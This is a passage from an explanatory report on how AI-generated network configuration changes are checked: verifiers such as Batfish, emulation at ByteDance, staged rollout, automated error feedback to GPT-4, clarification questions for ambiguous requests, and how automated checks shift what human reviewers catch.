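The telecoms questions were multiple choice, and Touchstone had no usable check for them. A wrong option is as well formed as the right one and nothing in the question rules it out, so a program would need to know the answer to reject it. Touchstone could rely only on agreement between the models, and Touchstone did barely better than the best of them. An engineer who asks an AI system which setting a manufacturer recommends has no usable check either, and has to look up the answer.

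The translation results may also be better than they would be in ordinary work. The test requests include every address, but a real operator might write "the finance servers". A correct translation would then contain addresses that are not in the request, and the first check would reject it unless the check also had access to a list of the company's servers.

A false-accept rate depends on the AI as well as the check. Suppose a check stops 80% of wrong outputs and no correct ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, about 2.2% of the outputs that pass are wrong. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, about 0.2% are. An organisation therefore can't assume that Touchstone's 5.6% false-accept rate would hold with a different model. GPT-5.5 alone made fewer translation errors than Touchstone, so the reasons to use Touchstone are privacy and cost.

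### Network verifiers

Batfish, one of the most widely known network verifiers, reads all the configurations and simulates how the routers exchange routes until the routes stop changing. It then works out where each router would send every possible packet. This lets it test a rule such as "no guest can reach the payroll server" and, if the rule fails, give an example of a packet that breaks it.

This catches errors that are hard to find by reading one device's file. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced Batfish, reports many broken rules in the networks of two large universities. The operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day. Batfish can now analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes, according to *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and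 colleagues, 2023), so speed is no longer a serious obstacle.

A pass from Batfish applies to one situation, with particular links working and particular routes arriving from outside. Other verifiers convert the network into logical formulas and can test a rule against all link failures and outside routes at once. Both kinds of result depend on how accurately the program models the routers, and people have mostly written these models by hand.

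Many networks use features that these models don't cover. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's network, and it failed to read any of them because they used features it didn't support. They also surveyed 30 network engineers, and only 30% had tried to use a verifier. Among those who knew of such tools, 74% named missing features as a barrier. The sample is small, Google's network is unusual, and most of the researchers work at Google and are arguing for a different method. Still, a company should check that a verifier can read its configurations before relying on it.

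Verifiers also have bugs. In *Metha*, Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021) generated valid configurations and compared three well-known tools with real router software. They found new bugs in all three tools, and the developers confirmed most of them. Such a bug can make a verifier miss a real error or report one that doesn't exist.

AI may make verifiers easier to extend. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) describes how coding agents added three missing features to a verifier. The agents compared the verifier's results with those of a trusted simulator or emulated routers, and revised the code wherever they differed. Each feature cost between about $19 and $42, and the finished versions passed every test. In one case the agents first followed the published standard, then found that the router software compares routes in a different order.

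But passing the tests didn't mean the verifier was correct. In every run, after the verifier had passed all its existing tests, a second agent read the code and wrote new ones, some of which failed. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that nothing shows how many bugs remain when that agent can't come up with more tests. They add that verifiers written by people don't come with proofs of correctness either.

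Even a perfect verifier would test only the rules it is given. At Rogers, a verifier could perhaps have computed that the core routers would receive far too many routes, but it would have reported a problem only if someone had written a rule limiting the number. An engineer who thought of that rule might also have set the limit on the routers themselves.

### Emulation

An emulator runs the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary servers and links these virtual routers the way the real ones are linked. Nobody has to model how the routers behave, so emulation can reveal undocumented quirks.

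ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built an emulator called Crescent for this purpose. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Crescent* that changes caused about a third of the company's network incidents over three years, and that 30% of those incidents involved behaviour specific to one manufacturer. In one of these, an engineer disconnected a switch from its neighbours for maintenance and reconnected it. On that make of switch, disconnecting a group of neighbours also deletes the configuration lines that apply the group's routing policy to them, and reconnecting doesn't restore those lines. All the traffic then took one link and congested it.

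A reviewer reading the two commands would have seen an action and its exact opposite. An emulator could have exposed the error, but only if it included the surrounding routers and someone compared the routes before and after.

ByteDance introduced the Crescent emulator in late 2020 and later made it compulsory for critical changes. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after its introduction. Gao and colleagues credit Crescent with a significant reduction, but there was no comparison group. The number of changes also grew very quickly, so the rate could have fallen partly because a larger share of them were routine.

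Emulation needs far more computing power than simulation. Each emulated switch at ByteDance takes between 1 and 16 gigabytes of memory, and *REAL*, by Xia, Li and colleagues, calls emulation impractical for large networks. ByteDance reduces the load by emulating all its core devices but only a sample of the others, less than 2% of the total. More than 90% of its change-related incidents had started on core devices. This shortcut relies on the other devices having standard configurations, which many companies can't assume.

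An emulator also shows how the network behaves in only one situation at a time. A network with 1,000 links has 1,000 possible single-link failures and 499,500 possible two-link failures, so engineers can't try them all. Krentsel and colleagues propose using an emulator to work out the routes and a verifier to test every possible packet against them. This avoids most errors in the model of the routers, but each run still covers only one situation. Emulated routers also lack the real hardware, so they may run out of memory at a different point than real routers would.

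### Gradual rollout and automatic reversal

The last check takes place on the real network, where engineers apply the change to a few routers, measure what happens and continue only if the results look normal. Some routers can also apply a change provisionally and restore the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a set number of minutes. If a mistake locks the engineers out, the router then undoes it without their having to reach it.

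A small first group of routers may not reveal a fault. If a change breaks one router in 100 and the first group has ten, there is about a 90% chance that all ten work. A fault may also appear only under particular conditions, such as when a link fails or the monthly payroll transfer runs. A change that gives guests access to a private server interrupts no traffic, so measurements of lost traffic would never trigger a reversal.

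Some faults, like the one at Rogers, spread too quickly for a gradual rollout to contain. If the Rogers router had automatically restored its deleted filter after ten minutes, the outage might have been much shorter, though engineers might still have had to restart the core routers.

Reversing a change requires restoring a saved copy of the old configuration. ByteDance's engineer reversed the first command with its opposite and ended up with a configuration different from the original. A company can test its reversal procedure by applying and reversing a change in an emulator, then comparing the configuration files from before the change and after the reversal.

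### Sending errors back to the model

In 2023, Mondal and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do most of the fixing itself when automated checks found errors in its draft configurations. One program checked each draft's syntax and, if the draft passed, another checked its behaviour. A simple script turned each error into a plain-language instruction for GPT-4, which then tried again. A person stepped in only when GPT-4 got stuck.

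| Task | Automatic prompts | Human prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router | About 20 | About 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Stop seven routers from carrying traffic between internet providers | 12 | 2 | 6 to 1 |

Assuming a person would otherwise have written every prompt, the loop reduced the number they had to write by about 90% in the first task and 86% in the second. Both configurations eventually passed their checks. GPT-4 sometimes introduced a new error while fixing another, or brought back one it had already fixed, so it was important to repeat all the checks after each fix.

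Fixing the remaining errors took an engineer's understanding. In the second task, a filter should have blocked routes that carried any one of several labels, but GPT-4's version blocked only routes that carried all of them. The verifier supplied an example of a route that got through, but GPT-4 couldn't fix the filter until a person told it to put each condition in a separate block.

The measured saving is only a rough guide to how much work was saved, because it counts prompts rather than minutes, and the two human prompts were probably the hardest to write. The study covered only two tasks, and the researchers copied the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand because they had no direct access to the model. They also expected the ratio to fall as models improved and left fewer errors for the loop to correct.

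Translation also suits this method unusually well, because the original configuration shows exactly what the new one should do. For most changes, someone first has to write the rules. If a rule is missing, the loop can finish with a configuration that passes every check and still breaks something. More rounds wouldn't help, because no check covers that error.

### When a request has two readings

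Sometimes no program can tell which of two configurations is right until the operator says which behavior is intended. Suppose a company's filter rejects every route that originates from a certain network, and an operator asks for a new rule that accepts routes to 100.0.0.0/16 with a certain label. If a route fits both rules, the router accepts it when the new rule comes first and rejects it when the old one does.

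Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, built Clarify, a system that asks the operator to resolve ambiguity about where a new rule should go. A language model writes the rule by itself. Batfish then compares the possible positions for it and finds a route that would be treated differently depending on the position. Clarify shows the operator that route and the two outcomes to choose between.

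Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions. If the new rule overlaps with 100 existing ones, there are 101 possible positions, and seven questions are enough to choose between them. One list at a large cloud provider had over 100 pairs of overlapping rules. Answering the questions is much easier for a person than reading the whole list, because each question is about what should happen to one route.

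There is still little evidence that Clarify works. In a small invented network, it asked 17 questions while building the routing policies for three routers. The prototype could place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list, and in the preprint Mondal and colleagues call their work "only a toy demonstration". They didn't test whether operators answer the questions correctly. If an operator picks the wrong outcome, the resulting configuration will implement that choice.

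Asking too many questions would bring back approval fatigue. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) limits an agent to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions before it writes a configuration for cloud services. Five such questions can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so the agent needs to ask about the choices that would change the configuration most.

The model's uncertainty can help to choose the questions. Alsamarneh and Alhussein had a small model write each configuration 5, 10 or 30 times and measured how much the versions differed. Requests were more likely to be mistranslated when the versions differed more. The model's uncertainty about individual words also gave a clue to the cause. Uncertainty about values, such as a port number, tended to mean the operator had left them out, while uncertainty about the command's keywords tended to mean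 the description was vague.

Agreement between the model's repeated answers is useful for deciding which requests to query first, but not for deciding which are safe. With no extra information, the model matched the reference answer only about 20% of the time, and its level of agreement was a poor estimate of its accuracy. A model that makes the same mistake every time would also appear certain by this measure.

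### What 1,000 changes might look like

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 changes and 100 are wrong. Automated checks stop 80 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. The reviewer then sees 920 changes, of which 20, or about 2.2%, are wrong. If she catches half of those, 10 errors get through. Without the checks, 50 errors would get through at the same catch rate.

She may no longer catch half, though, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence for this effect comes from other kinds of work, so its size for network changes is uncertain.

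The checks also change which errors she sees. Suppose she would catch 60% of the 80 errors that programs can find, but only 10% of the other 20, which depend on facts outside the configuration. Without the checks, she catches 48 of the first group and two of the second, or 50% of the total. With the checks, only the second group reaches her, so her detection rate falls to 10%, although she is as careful and skilled as before.

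| | Share of errors she catches | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| No automated checks | 50% | 50 |
| Checks, and she is as effective as before | 50% | 10 |
| Checks, and only hard errors remain | 10% | 18 |
| Checks, and she approves everything | 0% | 20 |

The checks are therefore worth having even if they make the reviewer useless. It is less clear whether she should keep reviewing in the old way. At ten minutes per change, she spends about 153 hours on the 920 changes. That is about 15 hours per error found if she catches ten, and 77 if she catches two. She may also reject correct changes, and sending back 3% of the 900 correct ones would needlessly delay 27 of them.

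Choosing which changes she reviews could help more than asking her to concentrate harder. Suppose a fifth of the 920 changes affect core routers, and they contain 16 of the 20 errors. If she reviews only those 184 changes, almost 9% of them are wrong, and she can spend 50 minutes on each without working longer. She would not see the other four errors, but they would probably do less damage because they affect less important routers.

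### What people should check

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* suggests that language models should resolve ambiguity and propose changes, while other programs decide whether the proposals are correct. This is sensible for anything a program can compute. A verifier can trace packets through a list of 300 rules in seconds, so a reviewer should spend her time on the four other things she has to check.

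The first check left to the reviewer is intent. She should compare what the operator wanted with what the verifier or emulator shows the network would do, for example which users would gain or lose access to which servers. An AI-written explanation is a poor substitute for this comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that a misleading explanation can lead operators to adopt a wrong configuration. The reviewer may also know that the request itself is a mistake, for example because it gives access to a contractor who left last week.

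The reviewer should also look for missing rules. A report that a change passed 200 tests doesn't show whether any of them covered the danger in this change. If a change removes a filter, she could ask whether any test would fail if the extra routes overwhelmed another router. If none would, that check can become a new rule, which the verifier then applies to every later change. Unlike ordinary approval, catching one error this way may prevent many others.

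The right time for a change depends on facts that a configuration rarely contains. A correct change can be a bad idea an hour before a hospital moves its records to a new system, or when the only engineer who understands the old routers is away. Several correct changes on the same night can also make it harder to find the cause of a fault, as Rogers discovered.

Finally, the reviewer should ask how much damage the change could do if every check were wrong. A mistake on an office switch might cut off 40 people, while the same mistake on a core router might cut off a country. Before approving a change to a core router, she should know who can reverse it and how they would reach the router if the network were down. If nobody can tell her, she should reject the change even if its commands are correct.
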